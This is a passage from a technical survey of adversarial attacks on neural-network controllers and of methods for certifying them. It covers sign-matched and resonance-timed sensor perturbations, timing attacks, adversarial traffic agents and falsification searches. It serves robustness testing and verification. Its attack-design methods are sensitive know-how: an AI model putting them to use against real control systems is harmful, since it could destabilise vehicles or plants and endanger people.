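All of this requires a differentiable model. Yaghoubi and Fainekos require smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A corner at one point is a minor obstacle, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui allow any slope between 0 and 1 there. Flat stretches are a bigger obstacle. One of their examples is the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ with a two-neuron controller that computes $-1.5x$ and limits the result to between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the command is −1, and small errors in the reading do not change it, so the derivative is exactly zero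 and PGD does not move. But a reading that is 0.5 too low weakens the command to −0.75, and the next state is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Larger initial perturbations can get the search off the flat stretch, but the gradient does not show how large they must be.

An attacker can still estimate the gradient from repeated simulations when the equations are unavailable or there is a camera between the plant and the network. Havens and colleagues do this for the starting state, which requires one more simulation than there are state variables. For a sequence of perturbations, the number of simulations grows with the length of the run, and they leave the search for worst-case disturbances to future work, partly because of the number of variables.

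As with classifiers, failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Havens and colleagues note that a single starting state that ends too far from the target disproves a claimed region of attraction, but confirming the claim requires the global maximum, which gradient ascent may miss. They restart the ascent from several random points and use the worst result to approximate the maximum. Yaghoubi and Fainekos similarly combine gradient steps with random sampling or with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum. The one-neuron loop needs no search because monotonicity determines the worst sequence.

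## Theory: worst-case perturbations of a linearised loop

An analyst can also find the worst perturbation sequence for a linear loop without a search, even when the loop is not monotone. The derivatives $F_x$ and $F_\delta$ are the same at every state, so the backward recursion gives the same weights whatever the perturbations are, and the analyst can write down the worst sequence directly. For a nonlinear loop, one can attack the linearisation and try the result on the true loop, or treat the true loop as a linear model plus an error of limited size and prove a bound.

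### The sign-matched sequence

Write the linear loop as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B\delta_t$, and let $z = c^{\mathsf T}x$ be the one quantity that matters, such as the angle of a pole. If the loop starts at rest, repeated substitution gives

$$z_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} h_k\,\delta_{T-1-k}, \qquad h_k = c^{\mathsf T}A^kB.$$

The final value is a weighted sum of past perturbations, and $h_k$ is the weight of the one made $k$ steps before the last. No term can exceed $\varepsilon|h_k|$, and a term reaches that value when the perturbation has the same sign as its weight. The attacker chooses every perturbation separately, so all the terms can reach their maximum together:

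$$\delta_{T-1-k} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h_k), \qquad \max z_T = \varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}|h_k|.$$

For a truly linear loop this formula is both the best attack and a certificate, since no permitted sequence can do more.

If all the weights have the same sign, the worst sequence is a constant offset. In a loop that oscillates, the weights change sign. Take

$$x_{t+1} = -0.81\,x_{t-1} + \delta_t.$$

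Each value is the one from two steps earlier with its sign flipped and its size reduced by 19%, so a disturbance decays while oscillating with a period of four steps. The weights are $0.9^k\cos(k\pi/2)$, or 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.656, …. Under a constant bias $\varepsilon$ they mostly cancel, and the loop settles at $\varepsilon/1.81 = 0.55\varepsilon$. Under the sign-matched sequence their magnitudes add up, driving the loop towards $\varepsilon/0.19 = 5.26\varepsilon$, about 9.5 times as far.

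Every perturbation in the following table has size $\varepsilon$, and only the timing differs.

| Sign of the perturbation | Largest deviation in the long run |
|---|---|
| constant | $0.55\varepsilon$ |
| flips at every step | $0.55\varepsilon$ |
| flips every two steps | $5.26\varepsilon$ |
| flips every four steps | $1.09\varepsilon$ |
| random at each step | $1.71\varepsilon$ (standard deviation) |

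Flipping the perturbation every two steps does the most harm because it pushes in time with the loop's own oscillation, an effect called resonance. Testing only constant offsets would underestimate the danger in this loop almost tenfold, although a constant offset was the worst case in the one-neuron loop.

Random testing is not much help in finding the worst case either. The state exceeds $5\varepsilon$ only if the ten most recent perturbations with non-zero weight all have the right sign, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024. The gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations widens in loops that oscillate for longer, for the same reason that random changes have little effect on a linear classifier with many inputs.

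### Adding an error term

A nonlinear loop follows its linear model only up to an error $e_t$. This error acts like a second perturbation with its own weights, so the same kind of sum bounds its effect. However, the size of the error usually depends on how far the state strays, which is the quantity one wants to bound. One can instead assume a range $X$ for the state, compute the largest error within $X$, and check that the resulting deviation still fits inside $X$. If it does, a loop that starts at rest never leaves $X$, because the error would have stayed within its limit until the first step outside, and the sum would then keep that step inside as well.

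Suppose the oscillating loop has an added error of at most $0.1x_{t-1}^2$. The check becomes

$$5.26\,(\varepsilon + 0.1X^2) \le X.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it succeeds with $X = 0.316$, whereas the linear model alone would give 0.263. For $\varepsilon$ above 0.090, no value of $X$ passes.

Whether such a loop can actually diverge depends on the sign of the error, which the bound does not account for. With $e_t = -0.1x_{t-1}|x_{t-1}|$ each rebound is stronger, and the sign-matched sequence makes the state diverge once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.090. With the opposite sign each rebound is weaker, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the state never exceeds 0.43. Passing the check is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the state to stay bounded.

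Without a bound on its error, a linearisation gives only the loop's sensitivity to very small perturbations and a candidate attack to simulate on the true loop. If the attack violates the requirement in that simulation, the failure is real, however crude the linear model was. But the linearisation cannot establish how large a perturbation the true loop withstands, and in the one-neuron loop it did not predict the divergence.

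### A certificate for a network in the loop

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for neural controllers. With $e$ for the modelling error, their plant is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + B_w\delta_t + B_e e_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + D_w\delta_t,$$

and the network computes $u_t = \pi(y_t)$. The error may depend on the state, the control and the perturbation, as long as a known multiple of these signals limits its size.

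The traditional approach bounds the network with a single number $\gamma$, so that its output is never more than $\gamma$ times its input. The loop is certified as stable if $\gamma$ times the plant's largest amplification from control to measurement is below 1, with an allowance for modelling error. This test is often very conservative. For example, if a network has a slope of 10 near zero but its output never exceeds 1, $\gamma$ must be at least 10, so the bound allows a control of 10 when the measurement is 1.

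Wang and colleagues instead use a static verifier, a program that takes a range of network inputs and returns a range that provably contains all the outputs. These programs were written for image classifiers and know nothing of feedback. Suppose the verifier shows that $|u|\le\bar u$ whenever $|y|\le\bar y$, and that $\bar e$ limits the modelling error in the same region. Let $|\Phi_{yu}|$ stand for the sum of the absolute weights from control to measurement, and likewise for the other pairs. The feedback condition is

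$$|\Phi_{y\delta}|\,\varepsilon + |\Phi_{yu}|\,\bar u + |\Phi_{ye}|\,\bar e \le \bar y,$$

together with a similar one for the signals on which the error depends. The proof goes step by step. The first measurement is within $\bar y$, so the first control is within $\bar u$. The condition then keeps the next measurement within $\bar y$, and so on forever. The ranges therefore form an invariant set, and the same kind of sum gives a limit for the state.

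Wang and colleagues prove that this test succeeds whenever the traditional one does, and sometimes when the traditional one fails. Because the test depends only on ranges, the network need not be continuous, and they certified one whose output had been rounded to discrete levels. The test shows that the signals stay bounded, but not that the loop returns to its target. Wang and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters while an attacker keeps perturbing the loop. That is fair, but an operator would also want to know whether the loop recovers once the attack ends.

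An unstable plant needs one more step, because its weights grow and their sum is infinite. The analyst splits the network into a linear part and a remainder, $\pi(y) = K_0y + \pi_0(y)$, and treats the linear part as part of the plant. $K_0$ can be the network's slope at the target or the average of two linear bounds from the verifier. If $K_0$ stabilises the plant, the test applies to the remainder. The algorithm first assumes a measurement range of zero and computes the range that results. It then assumes a range slightly wider than the computed one and repeats until the computed range fits inside the assumed one or exceeds a limit.

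### The attack and the cart-pole tests

Their attack is the sign-matched sequence for this stabilised linear part. It ignores what the remainder $\pi_0$ and the modelling error contribute to the final state, so a more damaging sequence may exist. A simulation with the full network still shows the sequence's actual effect, so this omission does not make the attack's results doubtful.

The test case was a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. Wang and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to control it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They changed the usual reward because many networks with a perfect score became unstable in longer simulations. The attacker could falsify only the reading of the pole's angle. The main comparison used linearised equations for the cart and pole but kept the nonlinear network.

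The traditional method could certify perturbations only up to 0.014 degrees. With the requirement that the pole stay within 0.70 degrees of upright, the new method certified perturbations up to 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large. The comparison favoured the traditional method, because its slope $\gamma$ came from sampling the network. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the traditional method's figure was not strictly a certificate. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2020) also claim a fivefold improvement in *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

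At a perturbation size of 0.07 degrees, random errors never moved the pole by more than 0.073 degrees in a million steps, which is more than five hours of simulated balancing. The designed attack moved it by 0.44 degrees within 50 seconds, about 29 times the standard deviation of the pole's movement under random errors. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack excites the loop's resonance, which random errors usually do not. An engineer with a limit of 0.2 degrees who relied on the random test would have wrongly judged the controller safe.

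For an error of 0.07 degrees, the worst possible deviation in this model is between 0.44 degrees, which the attack reached, and 0.70 degrees, the upper bound given by the certificate. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the attack reaches the certified bound, so the bound is exact. None of these deviations would make the pole fall, and at such small angles the linearised equations are accurate to better than 0.01%. Determining whether a larger error could topple the pole would require the nonlinear equations.

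Wang and colleagues also fitted the linear model to data from short simulations of the nonlinear cart-pole. They estimated the modelling error by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and taking the largest differences. With data from 100 simulations, the certified region came close to that of the known linear model. However, this procedure measures how well the data determine the best linear fit, not how far the real plant departs from every linear model. With enough data, the estimated error shrinks towards zero even though the plant is still nonlinear. For large angles, the certificate would need a separate bound on the difference between the plant and the linear model.

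### Attacks that feed back

A stable linear loop cannot diverge under bounded perturbations, because the sum of its weights is finite. An attacker who can read the loop's signals can instead make the perturbation proportional to them, so that it is small while the state is small. In the oscillating loop, setting $\delta_t = -0.19x_{t-1}$ turns the equation into $x_{t+1} = -x_{t-1}$, which swings forever, and replacing 0.19 with any larger number makes the swings grow.

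The factor 0.19 is the reciprocal of 5.26, the most that this loop can amplify a steady sine wave. By the small-gain theorem, a classical result in control theory, a stable linear loop remains stable under any stable linear feedback whose gain is below the reciprocal of this peak amplification. Glenn and Reid (2026), in *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design*, use the theorem to design attacks. They find the frequency that the linearised system amplifies most, then feed the signal back with a gain equal to the reciprocal of that amplification, timed so that the signal reinforces itself. They study nonlinear systems in general, motivated by power grids and gas pipelines, and use no neural networks.

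An attack of this minimal size takes the linear model only to the boundary between decay and growth, where the terms that linearisation discards decide the outcome. Their example is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2 - x_2^3 + \delta,$$

a mass on a spring with ordinary friction and an additional cubic friction. The attacker reads the velocity $x_2$. The peak amplification is 1, so the minimal attack is $\delta = x_2$, which cancels the ordinary friction. The linearised mass then swings forever. In the true system the cubic friction remains, the energy $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ changes at the rate $-x_2^4$, and the mass still comes to rest. If the cubic term had the opposite sign, the linearisation would be exactly the same, but the energy would rise and the state would run away.

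A slightly larger gain removes the ambiguity. For $\delta = (1+\eta)x_2$ the energy changes at the rate $x_2^2(\eta - x_2^2)$, which is positive at low speeds, so the mass moves away from rest. Glenn and Reid prove in general that for every small enough $\eta > 0$, the enlarged attack makes the equilibrium of the nonlinear system unstable. The hard part is to show that the critical eigenvalue, which sets the rate of growth or decay, crosses into the region of growth as the gain rises. Eigenvalues of such systems can change abruptly, but they show that the minimal size of the attack rules this out. Once an eigenvalue is in the region of growth, the nonlinear system is also unstable by a theorem of Lyapunov.

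Instability in this sense means only that the state does not stay near equilibrium. In the example, the cubic friction stops the growth and leaves a lasting oscillation. Balancing the energy gained and lost over one swing gives an amplitude of about $2\sqrt{\eta/3}$, or 0.12 for $\eta = 0.01$, which may be harmless. The theorem also requires equations that are smooth near the equilibrium, so it does not cover a ReLU controller with a corner exactly at the target. The attacker also has to know the linearised system.

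### Distance from a trusted linear loop

A linear loop can also serve as the standard against which one measures a neural controller. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare the real loop with a linear reference loop that has a conventional controller $\pi^*$ and starts from the same state. If $\hat x$ is the reference state, the two controllers differ by

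$$\pi(x)-\pi^*(\hat x) = \big[\pi(x)-\pi(\hat x)\big] + \big[\pi(\hat x)-\pi^*(\hat x)\big].$$

The first bracket equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by the deviation. The second is the training error along the reference trajectory. The analysis splits this error into a linear part and a remainder, and encloses the remainder and the plant's own nonlinearity between straight lines. An optimisation program then looks for a number $\gamma$ such that the L2 norm of the deviation over the whole run (the square root of its summed squares) is at most $\gamma$ times the combined L2 norm of the command signal and the reference state.

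For a simulated robot arm with one joint, they report $\gamma = 0.040$, but the published numbers are inconsistent. These numbers imply that at rest the network's torque rises by 11.21 per radian of deflection, while gravity's restoring torque rises by only 10. The arm would then move away from rest by itself, and no finite $\gamma$ could exist. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they do not describe the controller in the simulations.

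The paper also uses $\gamma$ to draw a band around the reference trajectory and states that the arm never leaves it. This does not follow, because a limit on the accumulated deviation does not limit the deviation at each instant. For example, a deviation of 1 that lasts a hundredth of a second contributes only 0.1. The paper derives a second bound that does limit the peak deviation, but the results for both examples are based on $\gamma$.

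Their second example is a simulated Mars lander, with bounds between 1.2% and 2.4% for the components of velocity and between 9.9% and 19.9% for those of position. In 100 random landings that started kilometres away, the lander missed its target by at most 170 m in one horizontal direction and 460 m in the other. The cart-pole results show that random runs are poor evidence of the worst case. Zenati and Aouf also plot two individual descents that stay within the computed band, one of which they describe in the caption as a failed landing. Staying close to a reference guarantees a safe landing only if the permitted deviation is smaller than the margin for error on the ground.

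The method has further gaps as a defence against attacks on sensors. The network in Zenati and Aouf's equations reads the true state, so an analyst would have to add false measurements as another input. The proof also assumes signals of finite total energy, which excludes an attacker who never stops. Zenati and Aouf note that it applies only to continuous time and smooth activation functions, whereas digital controllers work in steps and many use ReLU.

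## Simulation experiments: attacks optimised over whole trajectories

Most trained loops have no linear model with a known error bound, so researchers simulate them and search for inputs that make them fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues (2017) with first showing that adversarial examples work against neural network policies trained by reinforcement learning. They applied attack methods for classifiers to one observation at a time and did not search over whole runs. Lin and colleagues later perturbed only a few critical decisions and still led the policy into worse trajectories, so the timing of a perturbation matters as well as its size.

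The pendulum with the 3.27 N m motor and the controller $u=-20\theta-5\dot\theta$ shows why. When it is upright, a single wrong angle reading can cause a torque error of 3.27 N m, yet the loop recovers easily. Suppose instead that the pendulum is at rest, leaning 19.4 degrees, and one reading, used for a hundredth of a second, is 0.2 radians too low. The torque drops from 3.27 to 2.77 N m, an error of 0.5 N m. But the region of attraction ends at 19.47 degrees, and the pendulum gains 0.005 radians per second, which is enough to carry it out of the region, so it falls. An attacker who ranked moments by the error in the action would choose the upright case, which is harmless. The fast gradient sign method would also fail to find the harmful error, because at 19.4 degrees the command is far above the motor's limit and the derivative of the torque with respect to the reading is zero.

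Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks on critical moments often unrealistically assume that the attacker can interfere at arbitrary, scattered times. Another difficulty is that an undisturbed pendulum may never lean by 19.4 degrees. The attacker would first have to push it there with earlier perturbations, which requires planning the whole run.

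### Falsifying a requirement

A search over whole runs needs a score for each run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos take theirs from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how signals behave over time. Their main test case is a simulated steam condenser with five state variables, under a recurrent network with six of its own. The requirement is

$$\Box_{[30,35]}\ \big(87 \le p(t) \le 87.5\big).$$

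The box means "always", and its subscript gives the time interval in seconds, so the pressure $p$ must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Other symbols mean "eventually" and "until", and the usual logical connectives join the parts.

The robustness value of a run is the smallest distance between the pressure and either limit during those five seconds:

$$\rho = \min_{30\le t\le 35}\ \min\big(p(t)-87,\ 87.5-p(t)\big).$$

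The robustness can be at most 0.25, when the pressure is exactly in the middle of its allowed range. The tester controls the flow of steam into the condenser, which may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. This is a small disturbance to the plant, a quarter of a percent either way, and not a false reading. A constant flow of 4 gives a robustness of 0.206.

The minima make $\rho$ hard to differentiate, because a small change in the input can move the worst moment from one time to another. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says that most falsification tools use derivative-free heuristics because of this difficulty and the complexity of the simulated systems. Yaghoubi and Fainekos get round the problem by holding the worst moment fixed for one gradient step. They use the backward recursion, with linearisations of the loop, to reduce the squared distance between the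 state at that moment and the nearest state that would break the requirement. They then simulate again and recompute the worst moment.

This local descent, started from three constant flows, reduced the robustness from between 0.17 and 0.24 to about 0.0003 but never produced a violation. This is probably because the objective was a squared distance to the boundary, which is smallest on the boundary itself, so minimising it does not push the descent across. In a second test, on a system with two state variables and a feedforward network, the descent did cross the boundary, but the robustness was only $-7.7\times10^{-7}$. Numerical error in the simulation could account for a violation that small.

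Yaghoubi and Fainekos found clear violations only when they added their global search. The descent takes over after 50 samples in a row without improvement for random sampling, or 30 for simulated annealing. They ran each method 50 times on the condenser, for at most one minute per run.

| Search | Runs that found a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
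| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Annealing with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

The linearisations roughly double the time per simulation, but the combined methods need far fewer simulations. At least 50 of the 87 simulations were random samples, so the descent took fewer than 40. The comparison is uneven because the plain methods use no information about the inside of the loop, and they might have found a violation in a longer run. The violations are also small, at less than 0.4% of the width of the permitted range. Even so, a tester who had stopped after 600 random simulations would have approved a controller that breaks its requirement.

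Many falsification tools also restrict the input signal, for instance to straight lines between values at evenly spaced times. This reduces the number of variables but rules out fast changes. A tool that sets one value every ten steps could not produce the perturbation that flips every two steps, which did almost ten times as much damage as a constant one in the oscillating linear loop. Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid this restriction by adjusting the whole input signal directly.

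Recent papers generate candidate inputs in different ways. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses language models for the search, which in one problem chooses the throttle and brake signals for a vehicle starting at rest. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) keeps the optimal-control approach but applies it to a model of the system learned from data. Its definitions distinguish runs of the learned model from runs of the system under test, and a violation by the model is only a candidate until the system itself reproduces it.

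### Searching over starting states

*NeuralExplorer* also works without a model of the plant, but it learns how trajectories respond to changes instead of learning the equations of motion. Let $\xi(x_0,t)$ be the state at time $t$ of the run that starts at $x_0$. The sensitivity is the shift at time $t$ that results from shifting the start by $v$:

$$\Phi(x_0,v,t) = \xi(x_0+v,t) - \xi(x_0,t).$$

A tester uses the inverse sensitivity to find what change to the initial state will move the state at time $t$ by a desired amount. For a linear system $\dot x = Ax$ and a displacement $v$, the sensitivity is $e^{At}v$ and the inverse sensitivity is $e^{-At}v$. For other systems, a neural network learns each function from about 30 or 50 recorded runs. Every pair of runs is a training example, so 50 runs give 1,225 examples, and cutting the runs into shorter pieces gives many more.

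To look for a failure, the tester picks an unsafe state, simulates from a random start and measures the gap between the final state and the unsafe one. The network outputs a new start that should close the gap, and the process repeats. Two of the test systems have neural controllers. They are Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and a quadrotor with six state variables. After five rounds, the gap had shrunk to 3–12% of its original size for the car and 2–13% for the quadrotor.

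The learned inverse sensitivity was much less accurate than that. Its mean relative error was 16% for the quadrotor and 70% for the car, although the paper's conclusion gives errors below 20%. These errors can waste simulations but cannot produce a false failure, because the search simulates the true loop in every round. The paper compares *NeuralExplorer* only on individual cases with S-TaLiRo, the falsification tool that Yaghoubi and Fainekos used for their global searches. *NeuralExplorer* needed fewer samples in some cases, and S-TaLiRo found a failure faster in others. Training the network also takes 10 minutes for the car and 25 for the quadrotor before the search can begin. The tester chooses only the starting state, so the method does not yet cover an attacker who interferes during the run.

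Havens and colleagues use their search for the worst starting state to estimate the size of the region of attraction. If PGD finds a starting state within an assumed radius from which the loop does not return to equilibrium, they try a smaller radius; otherwise they try a larger one. One of their pendulum controllers takes the last two camera images as input, a total of 42,336 numbers, but the search varies only the two numbers in the starting state, so each gradient takes three simulations.

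For a smaller pendulum network that reads the state directly, the estimated region had several times the volume of the region an earlier method could prove safe. Proofs of that kind are often conservative, so much of the extra volume may in fact be safe. On the cart-pole, the estimated radius was 0.181 for a controller that reads the state and 0.283 for one that reads images. Havens and colleagues compared these estimates with the true regions in a two-dimensional slice, and both estimates included starting states from which the loop does not return. They suggest that the cause was either the finite length of the runs or a local maximum in the search. For a cart with two linked poles, they report radii of 0.034 and 0.077 but no such comparison, because the region has six dimensions. If PGD misses a failure, the estimated radius is too large and the controller looks safer than it is.

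A test without a neural network makes the problem clearer. Havens and colleagues took the system

$$\dot x = -(1-x^{\mathsf T}Mx)\,x,$$

where $M$ is a positive definite matrix, because its exact region of attraction is known to be $x^{\mathsf T}Mx<1$. PGD handled it with up to 1,000 state variables, and the largest case took less than four hours on a laptop. An established method based on sums of squares has difficulty with more than ten. The estimates were slightly too large on the whole, which Havens and colleagues attribute to the threshold they used for a successful return. The equation suggests a different cause. A state outside the true region moves straight outwards and escapes to infinity, and their runs were long enough for this to happen from practically every such start. An exact search would therefore have rejected any radius that was noticeably too large. More likely, PGD missed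 the few directions in which the ball extends beyond the region, since everywhere else the final state is almost zero and the gradient gives little guidance.

### Accurate networks that fail without an attacker

Some loops fail even without a search for a bad input. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, trained networks to copy an optimal controller for a simulated fluid-like system that is unstable without control. The system has 64 state variables and two control inputs. They trained ten networks of each design for each amount of training data. They measured each network's accuracy on 66,060 test points, then simulated the loop from 100 random starting states at the edge of the training region.

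Ordinary networks stabilised the system only if they were highly accurate, and some very accurate ones still failed. One followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then became unstable.

A small example shows how this can happen. For the plant $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, let the ideal law be $u=-0.3x$, and suppose that the network has learned

$$u = -0.3x + 0.01\sin(30x).$$

The network's error never exceeds 0.01. But the network's slope at zero is $-0.3+0.3=0$, so near the target it makes no correction, and small deviations grow by a fifth at every step. The loop settles about 0.076 from the target, on one side or the other. This agrees with a theorem by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues that if the largest error is small enough, the state ends up within a distance of the target proportional to that error. The theorem requires the largest error over the whole region, but a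 test set gives only the largest error at the points tested. Those points are sparse in 64 dimensions, since a set of 66,060 is just enough to put one in each corner of a 16-dimensional cube.

Their remedy is to build a conventional controller into the formula for the network:

$$u = \sigma\big(u^* - K(x-x^*) + N(x) - N(x^*)\big).$$

Here $K$ is the gain of a linear quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for the linearised plant, and $\sigma$ smoothly limits the control. Subtracting $N(x^*)$ makes the control correct at the target, as in the formula of Yang and colleagues. Every network of this form stabilised the system in all 100 simulations, even with little training data and low accuracy. But nobody attacked these networks, and Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues list robustness to measurement noise and disturbances among the tests still to be done.

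Anyone who attacks a learned controller therefore also has to simulate it undisturbed from the same starting state. Otherwise a failure that would have happened anyway may count as a success for the attack.

### Perturbing the readings throughout the run

An attacker who falsifies every reading has far more variables to choose than one who sets only the starting state. *Zero-One Attack* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two searches. The outer search uses no gradients (zeroth-order optimisation), and the inner one applies PGD or a similar method to the network (first-order optimisation), which gives the attack its name. The split lets the attacker avoid differentiating the plant and leaves the outer search with fewer variables. In a simulated runner such as Half Cheetah, the network has 17 inputs and 6 outputs. If the outer search chose the desired outputs and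 the inner search found the readings that came closest to producing them, the outer search would have about a third as many variables as a search over the readings.

Bak and colleagues also perturb when the controller runs. On a computer that runs several tasks, the scheduler usually guarantees that the controller runs once per period, but not at the same instant in each period. If the period is 20 milliseconds and the controller can run at any point in it, two successive runs can be almost 40 milliseconds apart or almost coincide. Between runs, the plant keeps moving under the old command. All the sensor readings can be correct, so a limit on sensor errors does not rule out this attack.

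They tested the attack on Half Cheetah with the strongest defence then available, a network retrained to withstand false readings. The attack on the readings degraded performance 195% more than the best earlier attack, and adding the timing attack raised the figure to 522%. If these percentages refer to additional degradation, the damage was about three and six times that of the earlier attack. The retrained network was therefore much less robust than the earlier attack had made it seem. The percentages don't measure how much of its performance the runner lost. If the earlier attack had reduced the reward by 5%, the new ones would have reduced it by about 15% and 31%. The reward in Half Cheetah depends mainly on how fast the runner moves, so a large loss may just mean that it runs slowly. Unlike the total reward, an STL requirement distinguishes a slow run from an unsafe one.

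Later attacks differ mainly in how they choose the sequence and what the attacker must know. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to generate the perturbations as a sequence, with attention to both short-term and long-term dependencies. It concentrates on moments of high advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. The trained model produces each perturbation in one pass, so the attacker does not need a new search at every step. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) attacks a simulated car whose control policy the attacker knows. It uses 10,000 sampled simulation runs to compute a bias meant to push the car off the track. A penalty for being easy to detect replaces the fixed bound $\varepsilon$. In a plot of 100 runs without an attack, the car never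 left the track. Under attack it sometimes did, and more often when the penalty was lower.

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) knows much less. It has only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by a different controller, and uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints. At every step, it reads the current observation, uses these two models to search for a harmful perturbation, and passes the falsified observation to the real controller. Each raw number in the observation may change by at most $\varepsilon$, so the same $\varepsilon$ can be a large error in an angle and a negligible one in a speed. The paper sets $\varepsilon$ separately for each environment, so results from different environments are hard to compare.

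*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the other extreme, an attacker who knows the whole run in advance. The target is a robot whose network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker optimises a single image patch over all frames of a run and then inserts it in every frame. The paper calls this setting unrealistic and treats it as a theoretical upper bound. As written, though, the formula computes the robot's actions from frames recorded in advance. In a closed loop, the camera's view changes as soon as the robot deviates, so the later frames differ from those used to optimise the patch. An attacker who simulated the loop with the patch in place would account for this and might do more damage.

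*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment and keep an internal memory, includes attacks on only the first or only the second half of a run. The first-half attacks test whether the damage outlasts the attack. If an agent does not recover, *ARB4WM* takes this as a sign that the false observations have corrupted its memory. Another possible explanation is that the attack moved the plant out of its region of attraction, in which case even an agent with a perfect memory could not recover. To separate the two, a tester could stop the attack, leave the plant where it is and restart the agent with a fresh memory.

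In all these experiments the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible within a limit. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* looks instead for the smallest noise that makes a loop fail.

### An adversary in the traffic

An attacker can also change the situation that the sensors measure, without tampering with the sensors themselves. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested two networks that make a simulated car follow another at a distance of two seconds. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. A third network drove the car in front and learned by trial and error to cause a rear-end collision. It had access to the follower's speed and acceleration and the gap between the cars, but not to the follower's network. To keep its driving plausible,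 Kuutti and colleagues kept its speed within a set range and allowed it to accelerate by at most 2 m/s² and brake by at most 6 m/s². They trained it five times for each speed range, with 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes per run.

| Speed range of the car in front | Average collisions per 2,500 episodes, imitation learning | Average collisions per 2,500 episodes, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
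| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The collisions showed that the imitation network kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to pull away, wait until the follower was accelerating hard, and then brake fully. These failures are real for the simulated car, since the readings were correct and the manoeuvres were within the limits. Whether a real car with the same network would crash also depends on how accurately the simulation models its brakes, tyres and delays.

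In earlier tests, each network had driven for ten hours behind a car that followed manually defined manoeuvres, and neither had crashed. Those results had suggested that the imitation network was safer. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that their method finds weaknesses that manual tests miss, but the two kinds of test differed greatly in length. Ten hours correspond to 120 episodes, and the adversary needed between 245 and 1,031 episodes on average to cause its first collision with the imitation network, so it too would usually have caused no collisions in its first ten hours of training.

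The results for the other network depended even more on the length of the search. In the range from 17 to 35 m/s, the first collision came after 2,451 episodes on average. No training run was longer than 2,500 episodes, so none of these first collisions can have come before episode 2,255. If Kuutti and colleagues had stopped each run at 2,200 episodes, they would have recorded no collisions in this range. They recorded none in 25,000 episodes across the two ranges with a top speed of 30 m/s. The network may be unable to crash under those conditions, or the adversary may have needed more time.

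## Computer-checked proofs: smallest attacks and guaranteed safe sets

Only a proof can settle whether the car-following network that Kuutti and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning can crash at the lower top speed. One run is enough to prove that a failure exists, but a proof that no permitted perturbation causes one has to cover infinitely many runs.

An ordinary simulation proves neither, because computers round numbers and an unstable loop magnifies the rounding errors. If the one-neuron loop starts at the edge of its region of attraction, near 1.29, small deviations grow by 12% at every step. Within a few hundred steps, an error in the sixteenth decimal place determines whether the simulated state returns to zero or runs away. Verification programs therefore use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit, and rounds the lower limit down and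 the upper limit up. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares verification tools, including CORA, which starts with random simulations. If a simulation breaks the requirement, CORA repeats that run with guaranteed limits to confirm the failure. Otherwise it tries to prove that no run can fail.

### A safe interval for the one-neuron loop

For the loop $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.3\tanh(x_t+\delta_t)$, the proof of safety takes a few lines. Let $|\delta_t|\le 0.1$ and suppose that $|x_t|\le 0.31$. The next state rises with $x_t$ and falls as $\delta_t$ rises, so it is largest at $x_t = 0.31$ and $\delta_t = -0.1$:

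$$1.2\cdot 0.31 - 0.3\tanh(0.21) = 0.3720 - 0.0621 = 0.3099.$$

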